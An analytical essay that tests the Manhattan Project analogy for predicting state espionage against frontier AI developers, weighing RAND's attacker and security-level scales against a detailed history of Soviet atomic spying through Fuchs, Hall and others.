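# Limits of the Manhattan Project analogy for estimating espionage pressure on AI developers

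## What does the Manhattan Project analogy say about spying on AI developers?

The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It started in 1942 and tested a bomb in July 1945. The bomb's designers worked at Los Alamos, a closed town in New Mexico. A few people inside the project, most notably the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, also worked for Soviet intelligence. The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, including the design of the plutonium bomb, which the Soviets received from two separate sources. The Soviet Union tested a copy of that bomb in August 1949.

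Several writers on AI security expect leading AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to draw the same kind of attention. These companies train frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. A model's weights are a large file of numbers that stores what the model has learned, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. The developers also hold algorithmic insights, meaning knowledge of how to train better models, which is found in code, documents, experiments and people's heads.

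Talk of "rising espionage" conflates espionage pressure, attacker priority and access, which can change independently. Espionage pressure is the total effort by states and rivals to obtain a developer's secrets, whether or not they succeed. Attacker priority is how highly an intelligence service ranks the developer among its targets, which determines how many people and how much money it will commit and how much risk it will accept. Access means the openings an attacker has, such as recruited staff, trade contacts or network connections.

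Theodore Hall's case shows why a target's priority should be distinguished from an intelligence service's access to it. In 1944, aged 19, Hall approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to spy. This gave Moscow a source at Los Alamos, whether or not the bomb's rank among Soviet targets had changed. A service can also rank a target first, spend heavily for years and get nothing. The number of stolen documents is therefore a poor measure of espionage pressure, even though the thefts are the best-remembered part of the atomic story.

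### The inference, step by step

The argument from the Manhattan Project to AI has five steps, and four differences between the 1940s and today give reason to doubt specific ones.

| Step | Difference that puts it in doubt |
|---|---|
| 1. The bomb's perceived value rose during the war. | None of the four. This is a matter of dates and documents. |
| 2. Soviet intelligence gave the project higher priority as a result. | Volunteers: people who offer secrets unasked can produce a flow of material that looks like priority and isn't. |
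| 3. Higher priority became successful theft. | The wartime alliance and the volunteers: both supplied access that priority alone might not have bought. |
| 4. The perceived value of frontier AI is rising, so foreign services will move AI developers up their lists. | Competing firms: the value is spread over several companies that sell their products and poach each other's staff, so a state can buy or hire some of what it would otherwise steal. |
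| 5. AI developers should therefore prepare for the most capable state attackers. | Model weights: a thief gains something different from a file than from a set of plans, which changes both the prize and the defence. |

The first three steps describe a single case. The fourth applies it to another technology, on the assumption that intelligence services generally rank targets by how valuable they believe them to be. The link from priority to theft looks weakest because two of the differences affect it. If Soviet theft depended mostly on the alliance and the volunteers, the same Soviet priority without them might have produced far less.

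The lack of an easy way in would not by itself lower the pressure on AI developers, because an intelligence service that badly wants something then has a reason to spend more on the hard ways. Some differences from the Manhattan Project also give reason for more concern. Someone who stole the plans of a plutonium bomb still had to make the plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights already has the finished model.

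### Who uses the analogy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest version of the claim in "Lock down the labs", part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He predicted that AI would become "the #1 priority of every intelligence agency in the world", and that China would put billions of dollars and thousands of employees into infiltrating American developers. The prediction depends on how important governments believe AI to be. Aschenbrenner thought the Chinese Communist Party had probably not yet grasped the importance of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system able to do any intellectual work that people do), and so had not yet turned to its most extreme methods. He called this the saving grace. American security had to stay ahead of a growing threat, which is easier than meeting the worst case at once.

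Aschenbrenner's atomic history is about Germany, though. In 1940 Leo Szilard pressed Enrico Fermi to withhold his measurements of how graphite absorbs neutrons. The German physicist Walther Bothe then got his own measurement wrong and had no published figure to check it against, so the German programme chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the programme. The episode is decent evidence that scientists can set a rival back badly by not publishing, but it isn't evidence that a rival's spies try harder as the value of a project becomes clearer, which is what he predicts.

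*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) relies more on testimony than on history. Harris and Harris, who run the consultancy Gladstone AI, interviewed over 100 people, including intelligence professionals, special forces operators and staff of AI developers. They concluded that China has "almost certainly" penetrated every American frontier developer. They also expect China to steal a company's model weights and sabotage its data centres as the company nears superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks. Some of the security specialists they spoke to, including former National Security Agency officers, considered this the most likely outcome on the present course.

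The penetration claim is about access China already has, while the claim about last-minute theft is a forecast of how high a priority China will give it. The first could be true today even if AI developers are only a middling priority for China. Outsiders can check little of it because most of the witnesses are anonymous and the published text is partly redacted, although Harris and Harris also cite public cases.

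*Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (AI Frontiers, 2025) opens with Los Alamos. It describes the fences, cover stories, monitored letters and background checks on a workforce of nearly 129,000, and asks what the equivalent would be for a government AI project. It argues that success would give the United States so much leverage that rivals would find nearly any effort to infiltrate the project worthwhile. The article presents the Manhattan Project as a model of tight security and never mentions the Soviet agents who got past that security, though this failure is the project's most relevant feature for the question of espionage.

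Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project supports a more modest conclusion about espionage against AI developers. The best estimates are that the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen American designs, so theft saved it perhaps two or three years. Theft also helps a follower most when the leader's advantage lies in ideas compact enough for one person to carry away. To the extent that AI progress comes from large amounts of computing power, stolen ideas help less, though stolen engineering details might still help a good deal.

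### A new Manhattan Project is a separate proposal

Many people who invoke the Manhattan Project want the government to launch another one. In its 2024 report to Congress, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended such a programme for AGI. That proposal concerns state funding and control. The claim about spying is a narrower prediction about what foreign intelligence services will do, whoever owns the data centres, so a person can accept it and still strongly oppose a national project. Harris and Harris, who favour deep government involvement, say that sabotage is just as likely if development stays in private hands.

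The distinction matters for reading the critics. In 2019 Martin and Halina, in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project*, took aim at calls for a crash programme, and none of their five objections concerns espionage as such:

- Physicists had settled the principles of fission before the project began, while nobody yet understands the principles of intelligence.
- The project had a narrow engineering problem, with an unmistakable test of success.
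- Refugees from Europe had put an unusual share of the world's experts within reach of one government at war.
- The state spent $2 billion, about $30 billion in 2019 money, on a single coordinated effort.
- Fear of a German bomb drove the people working on it.

The narrowness of the Manhattan Project's problem does matter for spying. An intelligence service that knows what a bomb requires also knows what to ask its agents for, and the test of July 1945 left no doubt that the design worked. AI has no agreed test of that kind. People disagree about what would count as AGI, so a foreign service has no obvious date on which to make AI developers its top priority, and different services may choose very different dates.

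Basic nuclear physics was open, and the Manhattan Project's secrets lay in the engineering. In a field that is still working out its principles, a secret can be an idea. Researchers interviewed by Harris and Harris believed that some single insights could make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert could explain such an insight to another in ten minutes. If they are right, the unsettled state of AI research makes the field a rather good target for spies, even though it also makes the field a bad candidate for a crash programme.

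The concentration of experts affects spies' access. A single wartime government could gather its scientists in a closed town and impose secrecy on them, but AI companies that compete for staff cannot. The urgency of the war affects espionage less directly, because people in a hurry take shortcuts.

The objection that AI projects have far less funding than the Manhattan Project no longer holds. Martin and Halina found no AI project with a budget close to the Manhattan Project's, but Harris and Harris cite an expected $300 billion of infrastructure spending by the largest cloud companies in 2025, most of it for AI. That one year of spending is about ten times the Manhattan Project's total cost, though it is spread over several firms.

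Martin and Halina also granted that the United States, Russia, China and South Korea already treat AI as critical to future military power. The espionage argument depends more on that point than on any of the five objections above being false. Martin and Halina still advised against the comparison, because they thought that it fails on those five counts and that many who draw it do not have military uses in mind. They examined it so closely because invoking a famous success gives an argument authority, whether or not the likeness holds. Invoking a famous failure of secrecy can do the same, so it calls for the same caution.

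### From attacker priority to a security requirement

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) gives security teams a scale that is more useful than a forecast that "spies will try harder". The American research organisation interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attacks by the resources behind them into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5. Each class includes the abilities of all the classes below it and has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5, that should hold against it. The table takes the attacker classes from *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) and the summaries of the security levels from *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025).

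| Class and level | Attacker | What the security level should achieve |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, SL1 | Amateur attempts | Likely to stop them |
| OC2, SL2 | Professional opportunistic efforts | Likely to stop most |
| OC3, SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Likely to stop them |
| OC4, SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | Likely to stop most |
| OC5, SL5 | Top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | One could plausibly claim that it stops most |

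The classes differ greatly in skill and resources. An OC2 attack takes one competent professional a few weeks, with personal equipment and up to $10,000. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes an OC5 operation as comparable to 1,000 people working for years, with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art and a budget of up to $1 billion, 100,000 times the OC2 limit. They can also use state infrastructure and access that the state has developed over decades.

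The boundary between OC4 and OC5 matters most for the analogy. The same agency can operate at either level, and much of the difference between its standard and top-priority operations is how highly it ranks the target. RAND notes that even the most advanced states mount top-priority operations infrequently. Saying that a developer needs SL5 therefore implies that some major service will count it among its few most important targets, which RAND's scales cannot establish. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which extended the scales from weights to insights, says explicitly that the framework is conditional. It shows what protection an organisation would probably need if it wanted to protect a given secret against an attacker of a given capability. The assumption about the attacker has to come from elsewhere, and the Manhattan Project analogy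 is one popular source.

Present-day evidence is an unreliable substitute for the historical case. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND's experts disagreed far more about what the two most capable classes of attacker (OC4 and OC5) can do than about the lower classes. These problems probably explain some of the appeal of a historical case whose archives have partly opened.

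Thiergart and colleagues also reach OC5, but they reason from incentives rather than history. They argue that once a developer comes close to automating AI research, its models are increasingly valuable for speeding up further research and less so for sales to customers, which gives states strong reasons to take such a model or deny it to a rival. If they are right, the history of the 1940s adds only evidence about whether, and how fast, an intelligence service acts on such incentives.

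Speed matters because the protection takes a long time to build. The draft SL5 standard requires specially constructed facilities and a network with no outside connections, which a company must plan years ahead. For algorithmic insights, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the top levels of protection to include restrictions on researchers' travel and communication, and perhaps to require government help. A developer that waits for proof of an OC5 operation will start too late, but if it prepares early and no attack comes, it will have slowed its own research for nothing.

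Even people who accept the other steps of the inference can dispute the last one. AI Frontiers corrected its article on this point. The first version reported Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, as saying that any Manhattan Project for AI would need SL5; his actual view was that it would need SL5 only if keeping out top-priority state operations was critical. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy for models that could greatly assist cyber-attacks. The developer concedes that such models "might be of interest to well-resourced state actors" but settles on protection roughly equal to SL2, arguing that automated defences and social adaptation would limit the harm from a theft and that stronger security would hinder innovation too much.

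## How closely did Soviet spying follow the growing value of the bomb?

Soviet intelligence paid more attention to the atomic bomb as its value became clearer, but the increase was slow, and most of the best material came from people it had not gained through that extra attention. Seeing this requires distinguishing among priority, access, effort (the resources a service actually commits to a target), and the material the service obtains.

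Moscow also made spying on the bomb a priority before it made building one a priority. In August 1943, the intelligence service made the bomb the main task of its technical spies in Britain and America. Stalin did not give building a bomb similar priority until August 1945, after Hiroshima.

The fullest record of the spying is Vassiliev's *Yellow Notebook No.1*, which contains notes on the bomb project file kept by the Soviet security service, best known by its later name, the KGB. Alexander Vassiliev, a journalist and former KGB officer, made the notes by hand in the 1990s and later used them in *Spies* (2009), his book with John Earl Haynes and Harvey Klehr. He copied some passages and summarised others, according to *Alexander Vassiliev*, a profile on a website about the Alger Hiss case, so readers depend on his selection. The file also covers only part of the work of the GRU, Soviet military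 intelligence, which ran its own atomic spies. American codebreaking fills few of the early gaps. The KGB's New York station and Moscow exchanged nearly 1,300 messages in 1942, and the codebreakers read 23 of them, according to *VENONA Historical Monograph #2*, an American government history hosted by The Black Vault.

### The British report of 1941

In 1941 the MAUD committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, reported that an atomic bomb was feasible, and Soviet intelligence obtained a copy of the report. The historian David Holloway thinks the source was almost certainly John Cairncross, one of the Cambridge spies, according to the physicist Rudolf Peierls's review of Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) in The New York Review of Books. The book draws on Soviet archives and interviews. By September 1941 a source in London had also confirmed that Britain had decided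 to build the bomb, according to *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's summary of the book.

The reports changed Soviet ideas of what was possible. Until then, according to Högselius and Klüppelberg's *Bomb Geographies*, the Soviets had assumed that nobody could develop such a weapon in the foreseeable future. But the reports barely changed what Moscow spent. Soviet nuclear research had stopped after the German invasion of June 1941 and did not resume for more than a year. The KGB's follow-up in late 1941 seems to have been a handful of enquiries. In November the New York station reported that the American chemist Harold Urey was in London to work on an enormously powerful explosive. Moscow asked the London station to have Cairncross check, but he couldn't find out why Urey had come.

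Moscow was also slow to approach a promising source. In December 1941 the London station sent a profile of Bertel Broda, a Communist scientist who was moving to a government laboratory in Cambridge, where he would see British atomic reports and the American ones that Washington shared with Britain. A mutual friend said that recruiting him should be no trouble. A KGB officer did not meet him until January 1943, but by that August he was the KGB's main source on the bomb in both countries. The KGB would probably have met him sooner if it had made the bomb a high priority in 1941.

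### Did Beria believe the reports?

The usual explanation for the slow start is that Lavrenti Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. One KGB officer wrote to a colleague that Beria had thought from the beginning that the enemy was using disinformation to draw the Soviet Union into huge spending on work with no future. The Independent's review of Holloway's book quotes a threat that Beria supposedly made to an intelligence adviser: "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." Both stories come from former KGB officers, possibly the same man, and intelligence officers have an obvious motive to blame a disgraced chief for the neglect of their work. Cook's *Radioactive Leak* also describes Beria as sceptical in 1941, and credits Cairncross's material and a later source inside the British project with changing that.

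By contrast, another scholarly review, *David Holloway. Stalin and the Bomb*, interprets the Soviet archival documents as showing that Beria started and directed the atomic spying from the beginning of the war, and that in early 1942 he was the first to draw Stalin's attention to the British and American plans. The two accounts are more compatible than they seem, since a police chief can demand reports and still doubt them. Acting on the reports also took far more resources than collecting them, because it meant taking scientists and materials from a war that the country was losing.

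Soviet distrust of the stolen information also outlasted Beria's early doubts. Even after Fuchs supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, the Soviet designer Iulii Khariton and his colleagues checked everything themselves. Wellerstein (2015), in the comments to *Why spy?*, notes that Soviet scientists independently redid all the work. To that extent, the stolen documents were worth less to the Soviets than to the people who wrote them.

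### Flerov and the missing papers

Georgii Flerov, a physicist who had helped discover in 1940 that uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, worked out without any help from spies that the Americans had a secret project. He noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics. The subject had been moving fast, so it was more likely that the Americans had made the research secret than that everybody had lost interest. After failing to persuade his colleagues and Soviet officials to restart nuclear research, Flerov wrote to Stalin in April 1942.

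Flerov was right, but his inference was less remarkable than it sounds. TIME reported during the war that American scientific bodies had announced "voluntary censorship" of all U.S. scientific publications, that atom-smashing research at the University of California was now secret, and that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one. A foreigner could learn from this that nuclear physics had become sensitive. But plenty of other scientific work was also going unpublished, and the lack of publications didn't show how far the Americans had got. The kind of secrecy that Szilard had urged on Fermi kept measurements from rivals, but it also gave an attentive rival a hint about where to look.

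Peierls doubted that the letter would have been enough on its own. The KGB was already asking questions, having learned of the subject partly by luck. In March 1942 one of its American agents ran into Clarence Hiskey, a chemistry instructor at Columbia University, on the New York subway. Hiskey later told him about a bomb that could destroy the whole city. When the agent scoffed, Hiskey lost his temper and said he was working on it himself. Moscow replied on 5 April that Hiskey had exaggerated the progress but that the military use of uranium was "of great interest to us". It sent seven questions about how the Americans separated uranium-235 (the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs), how they meant to detonate the bomb and what the Germans had achieved.

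### A small programme with a large supply of secrets

Stalin authorised new nuclear research in September 1942 to see whether a bomb was feasible, according to Physics Today's *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. German armies were advancing through the Soviet Union at the time, and intelligence about a German atomic project also influenced him, so Soviet interest didn't rise only because of the value of the American work.

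For a few months, priority, effort, access and material all rose together. On 28 November 1942 Moscow ordered the London station to act immediately to get more material on uranium, because the leadership intended to make a "decision of national importance". The station proposed recruiting Broda in December, and an officer met him in January. Broda agreed to report every two or three weeks. This is the best example in Vassiliev's notes of higher priority producing access, although the KGB already knew about Broda.

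Igor Kurchatov, the physicist whom Stalin and Beria chose to run the programme, could read the intelligence but couldn't tell his colleagues that it existed. He passed on its contents by proposing lines of research and raising ideas in meetings and seminars. He told Mikhail Pervukhin, one of the officials in charge, that the material let Soviet physicists bypass many laborious stages of the problem. In mid-1943 he singled out 237 documents on plutonium and enriched uranium as especially valuable. The scientist best placed to judge the secrets was therefore convinced of their value two years before Hiroshima. But he still had very little uranium, almost no heavy water and too few working cyclotrons (machines for nuclear experiments), and stolen documents couldn't supply these.

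In August 1943 Pavel Fitin, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, complained that the new Soviet laboratory was taking far too long to get organised. He also called the spying unsatisfactory, "especially in the USA". The KGB and the GRU were chasing the same few scientists, which wasted effort and risked exposing both, and Fitin asked to take over all the GRU's atomic agents.

A KGB plan of the same date made the bomb "the main priority" for officers handling scientific and technical intelligence in Britain and the United States. But the plan named only one responsible officer in each country, and the priority applied only to the technical side of the service. This fell far short of the kind of top-priority operation that the draft SL5 standard is meant to withstand.

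### The sources at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs was already a Soviet agent when the KGB made this decision. The GRU had recruited him in Britain in August 1941, before the Soviet Union had any bomb programme, and he went to America in November 1943 as part of the British contribution to the Manhattan Project. When he moved to Los Alamos in August 1944, the Soviets gained a source there without having to penetrate the laboratory from outside.

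The KGB's new priority affected how Fuchs was handled, which could make him a more productive source. The KGB took him over from the GRU and sent its courier, Harry Gold, to meet him. The New York station reported his first materials on 25 February 1944, and at the second meeting he handed over 50 pages. The CIA's *Venona Part II Selected Messages 1939 1957* lists a decrypted New York cable of 9 February 1944 as "Gold meets Fuchs", which independently supports Vassiliev's notes. The GRU seemed never to have guided Fuchs or told him what it thought of his reports, so New York asked Moscow for assessments and further questions.

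Soviet intelligence still found few sources of its own. In August 1944 Moscow learned that a stranger had brought a top-secret document on the project to the Soviet consulate in New York. The New York station had mentioned this in a few lines of a list of enclosures. Moscow was furious that its officers had let the person go and told them they were leaving the matter "to chance". On 5 November Fitin approved a plan that included a complaint that New York had recruited only one atomic agent since the work began, and that this man didn't know whom he was helping. Most of Moscow's information about the American project was still coming through London.

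Theodore Hall had offered his services in New York about two weeks earlier, but the news didn't reach Moscow until 11 November. He had trouble passing on his secrets. The director of a Soviet film company's New York office refused to discuss military matters and sent him to a journalist who worked with the KGB, and the journalist took his report. When no Soviet official appeared, Hall's friend Saville Sax carried a copy to the consulate. The bomb had been at the top of the KGB's technical list for fourteen months. The KGB didn't find Hall through that ranking, but it helps to explain why Moscow responded with such interest once he came forward.

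The case of David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, better supports the idea that a spy service gains access to a target by making it a priority. Julius Rosenberg, an established KGB agent, coached Greenglass's wife before she visited her husband in late 1944 and asked him to spy. Greenglass agreed, and Moscow sent a list of questions about the site. His papers were useful, but the KGB already had Fuchs as a source, and Fuchs and Hall were more important sources on the bomb's design.

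The Soviet leadership's interest lagged behind all this. Kurchatov (1944), in *Letter, Igor V. Kurchatov, Director of the Soviet Nuclear Program*, told Beria on 29 September that the foreign effort was on a scale never seen in world science, while the Soviet situation remained "completely unsatisfactory". Judging from Merkulov (1944), *Letter from Boris Merkulov*, Beria ordered the security service that same day to find out more about uranium work abroad. If the two events were connected, Beria responded to a plea for resources by seeking more intelligence. However, the text of Merkulov's letter comes from a book by Jerrold and Leona Schecter, so it needs more caution than a document taken directly from an archive.

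By early 1945, Soviet intelligence had "a clear general picture" of the Manhattan Project, according to Holloway, as quoted in the review *Stalin and the Bomb*. In June, Fuchs gave Gold a description of the plutonium bomb and told him that a test would take place around 10 July. Stalin, Beria and the foreign minister, Molotov, still saw no reason to hurry. Soviet intelligence learned the details of Hiroshima from an American press conference, and on 18 August it asked its officers in New York to explain their complete silence.

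### After Hiroshima

Stalin learned from Hiroshima what the bomb could do to a country and what the United States might demand while it alone had one, though he learned little about the physics that his spies hadn't already reported. On 20 August 1945 he set up a Special Committee under Beria, and he told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked. By 1950 the CIA estimated that as many as 460,000 people were working on the Soviet bomb.

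The bomb also became a higher priority for the KGB. Fitin wrote that its use placed the subject "at the forefront of our intelligence work". A plan from that autumn called for new technical stations, with two people in San Francisco, two in Canada and five in Germany. It also called for sending 15 young Soviet scientists to study abroad and help with the spying. By November Beria (1945) was forwarding the physicist Niels Bohr's answers to Soviet questions to Stalin, with an assessment by Kurchatov.

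Soviet access shrank at the same time. On 8 September Moscow told New York and London to suspend contact with important sources for two or three months, except for a few meetings already planned, because it had learned that British and American counterintelligence were tightening protection of atomic research. After the FBI detained an agent in October, Moscow cut contact with Fuchs, Hall, Greenglass, Rosenberg and Gold. Fuchs did go on helping, and through him the Soviets knew that the United States had only nine bombs in 1946 and thirteen in 1947. But when Kurchatov's scientists began work on the hydrogen bomb, the ideas he had passed on proved misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. In 1948 the KGB was asking whether Greenglass, by then a partner in Rosenberg's struggling company, could get his old job back.

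According to the same autumn plan, the Soviet laboratory held up to 3,000 pages of stolen material from the KGB alone, and this material had "barely been used to this day". Kurchatov's praise for the 237 documents suggests that this was an exaggeration, and the KGB had an interest in blaming the laboratory. Secrecy probably explains some of the lack of use, since the plan included a request that Beria have the papers translated and stripped of clues to their origin so that more people could use them.

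Holloway asks what would have happened if Stalin and Beria had heeded their spies sooner, instead of waiting until Hiroshima to start a full-scale programme. He implies that espionage would have mattered more, because a larger programme could have used the secrets as they arrived. That seems right up to a point, but the Soviet Union would still have lacked uranium and would still have been fighting Germany. The published summary of Holloway's later chapter, *Stalin and Intelligence*, calls Stalin "undoubtedly correct" to keep his distance from the intelligence on the bomb. On that view, his choice was defensible however good the reports were, because the bomb could not have helped him win the war.

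### What did higher priority buy?

| Period | Priority | Effort | Access | Material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1941 | Low | A few enquiries | Cairncross in place, Broda known but not approached | The MAUD report |
| Winter 1942–43 | Rising | Urgent order to London | Broda recruited | British reports, and American ones held in Britain |
| August 1943 | Top of the KGB's technical list | One responsible officer in each country | Good in Britain, poor in America | Mostly through London |
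| 1944 to July 1945 | High for the KGB, much lower for Stalin | Growing, but still small | Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass at Los Alamos | The plutonium bomb's design |
| After August 1945 | Very high for both | New stations and specialist staff planned | Main contacts suspended | Some reports from Fuchs, little help with the hydrogen bomb |

The Soviets received the bomb's design while Stalin's interest was still modest, and the supply of intelligence weakened just as his interest peaked. This timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that rising priority drove the theft. The priority the KGB itself gave the bomb fits the dates better, because it rose in 1943 and the Los Alamos material followed in 1944 and 1945. But even where the KGB tried hardest on its own initiative, priority achieved little without a way to get access.

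Hiskey is the clearest example. The KGB had wanted to recruit him since April 1942. It planned to plant another scientist beside him, arranged letters of introduction, and paid $200 for someone to visit him in Chicago, where he had moved with the project. He never became the source it wanted, and in August 1945 Moscow called the delay "inexcusable". The GRU began cultivating Robert Oppenheimer, the scientific head of Los Alamos, in June 1942. In January 1943 the KGB thought recruiting him was impossible, but a year later it planned to try again, and it was still hoping for an opening after the war.

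The KGB had similar trouble at the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. In February 1945 it badly wanted Russell McNutt, an engineer who had passed it plant drawings, to take a job there, and offered to make up any loss of income. McNutt, who had a comfortable flat in New York and a summer hotel to run, declined. Another agent did take a job at the plant on KGB instructions, but the KGB then couldn't make contact with him. In March 1945, nineteen months after the bomb became the KGB's main technical priority, its New York office was still hoping to get as much good material on atomic work as it already had on aircraft and radar.

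By contrast, collecting from a willing source was cheap. The New York station budgeted $400 for the trips to collect Hall's reports in the spring of 1945. At that price, a service can pursue a target it doesn't rank very high, as long as someone inside wants to talk and the service is interested enough to send a courier.

Soviet spying did gain priority as the bomb's perceived value rose, but only after a long delay, so the record supports a weaker premise than the one writers on AI usually borrow. Almost two years passed between the first solid British reports and the KGB's plan of August 1943, and almost four between those reports and Stalin's crash programme. Stalin's decision came too late to cause the main thefts. The KGB's earlier decision helped it to manage Fuchs and take Hall seriously, and probably increased what both men delivered, but it did not create either source. If AI developers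 face the same pattern, a state could obtain some of their most important secrets years before its leaders decide that AI is their top priority.

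## How much did the spies owe to the wartime alliance?

The Soviets did their best atomic spying in 1944 and 1945, while fighting Germany alongside Britain and the United States. If the alliance gave them their access, their success is weaker evidence of what China could achieve against American AI developers, because Washington treats China as a rival. But some of what helped the spies had little to do with the alliance, and trade now provides some of the same opportunities.

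### Cover for intelligence officers

Soviet officials came to the United States to oversee deliveries under Lend-Lease, the American programme that supplied allies with war goods. They and a large diplomatic staff gave Soviet intelligence "a more than adequate reservoir of personnel" for spying, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official American history. At the Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, employees passed information to local Communists, who took it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. Recruiters also used the alliance to persuade American Communists, telling them that Washington was delaying victory by withholding information from its ally.

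The Soviet Union would have had some of this cover even without the alliance. It had kept an embassy in Washington since 1933, and it could have run the New York consulate where Hall's friend delivered his report even as a neutral country. The war brought more Soviet officials to the United States and gave them more reasons to meet American engineers.

Germany and Japan had no embassies in wartime America, and the project's leaders found no evidence that either had spied on it. The lack of diplomatic cover may not explain this, because Axis intelligence in America "was not very good", as the historian Alex Wellerstein said in an interview carried by WQXR, a New York radio station. A Cleveland newspaper had printed a story revealing enough to alarm the project's security staff, and apparently neither country noticed.

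### What the security system was for

In his 2021 history of nuclear secrecy, Wellerstein distinguishes three aims of the Manhattan Project's security:

- keeping the Axis powers from spying on the project;
- keeping wartime allies, including the Soviet Union, from spying on it;
- hiding it from Congress and the public, and keeping its own scientists from seeing the whole.

Wellerstein finds that the Manhattan Project's secrecy system broadly kept out the Axis and hid the project at home, but failed to keep out the Soviets. Hiding the project at home probably took attention away from spies. In The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?*, Wellerstein says that the administrators' greatest fear was losing their funding, since Congress could have shut the project down. Soviet spies had no interest in interfering with the project. Roosevelt did not tell his vice president, Harry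 Truman, about the bomb, so Stalin learned of it before Truman did.

American counterintelligence did look for Soviet spies, though. By February 1943 the FBI and Army investigators knew that information was leaking from Berkeley. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted some of them into jobs where it could watch them. This removed the sources but left the Soviet consulate in place, and less than a year later another Berkeley scientist was meeting its officials. In Chicago, where another laboratory worked on plutonium, the authorities also found a Soviet agent, and the laboratory dismissed his suspected contacts. But at Los Alamos, as Wellerstein points out, the security forces caught no spies, despite listening to telephone calls and reading the mail.

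The FBI and Army intelligence divided cases in a way that helped spy rings. Under an agreement revised in February 1942, the Army covered military establishments and the civilians working under military control, and the FBI handled most other civilian cases. A scientist inside the project was the Army's responsibility, while the courier he met outside fell more naturally to the FBI. The two agencies were hostile to each other. By the time the FBI learned about the agent in Chicago, in April 1944, he had obtained a good deal of technical information. This weakness had nothing to do with the alliance and would have helped a German spy just as much.

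The project's main internal protection was compartmentalisation, or giving each employee only the information the job required. This limited gossip and what a badly placed spy could learn, but it was much weaker against Fuchs, whose work required knowledge of the plutonium bomb's design. It also slowed research. Szilard told Congress that the bomb could have been ready eighteen months earlier without it, though he was one of its fiercest critics.

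### Communist pasts and a British clearance

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, weighed each scientist's security record against what that person could contribute. He later explained that "speed of accomplishment was paramount". Oppenheimer had given money to Communist-supported causes, and his wife and brother had been party members. In June 1943 an Army investigator reported that Oppenheimer might still have links to the party and suggested assigning him two bodyguards who would also watch him. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance the next month and called him "absolutely essential to the project".

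Groves took a risk in choosing Oppenheimer, although the Soviet files suggest that Moscow never managed to recruit him. The alliance probably made a Communist past look less alarming than it would by 1950. But the shortage of scientists and the fear of a German bomb would have pushed Groves towards the same choice even if the Soviet Union had been neutral.

The alliance with Britain was crucial in Fuchs's case. Britain cleared him for atomic work in 1941, according to the UK Government's *What’s the Context?* (2020). The Americans relied on Britain to vet the scientists it sent. According to a BBC account reproduced in the Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*, critics attacked the British security services after his trial for failing to check him properly, although he had never denied his Communist connections.

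The Americans were more careful about sharing documents with the British. British officials complained that Groves's staff used compartmentalisation as an excuse to withhold information. Yet Fuchs was working inside Los Alamos, where he could learn far more than he could have from most documents.

### Did the law treat spying for an ally more lightly?

A British court gave Fuchs 14 years in 1950. History Today's *Atom Spy Klaus Fuchs Jailed* describes this simply as the maximum that Parliament had set, and MI5's *Klaus Fuchs*, the British security service's own account, also gives it as the maximum without mentioning the alliance. EBSCO, a publisher of reference works, therefore seems to be wrong when it says in its entry on Fuchs that 14 years was the maximum because his crimes had involved an ally.

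The wording of the offence supports this. The Home Secretary told Parliament that the 1911 Official Secrets Act covered passing on information that "might be" useful to an enemy, directly or indirectly (Hansard, 1964). His list of people convicted of this offence, or of conspiring to commit it, included Bryan Linney, who had spied for communist Czechoslovakia in the 1950s and also received 14 years. The physicist Alan Nunn May, who had passed atomic secrets to the Soviets during the alliance, received ten.

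The alliance did affect whether Fuchs could be charged with treason, which carried the death penalty. The relevant form of treason was helping the king's enemies, and the Soviet Union was not an enemy when Fuchs gave it most of his secrets. The judge, Lord Goddard, called the crime "only thinly differentiated from high treason", according to *Fuchs Pleads Guilty*, a newspaper report from March 1950. Fuchs's barrister argued that three of the four offences could not have harmed the state because Russia had been an ally at the time, but Goddard still imposed the maximum sentence.

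American law was no more lenient. The United States executed Julius and Ethel Rosenberg in 1953 for a conspiracy that had begun during the alliance. It's therefore hard to argue that the spies of 1944 faced only a small legal risk, whatever they believed at the time.

Without the alliance, the Soviets would probably still have obtained some atomic secrets. Cairncross had become a Soviet agent before the war, and Fuchs's political loyalties also predated the alliance. But Soviet intelligence officers would have found it harder to work in America, and Britain probably would not have cleared a known Communist if the Soviet Union had still been on friendly terms with Germany.

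### Commerce as a source of access

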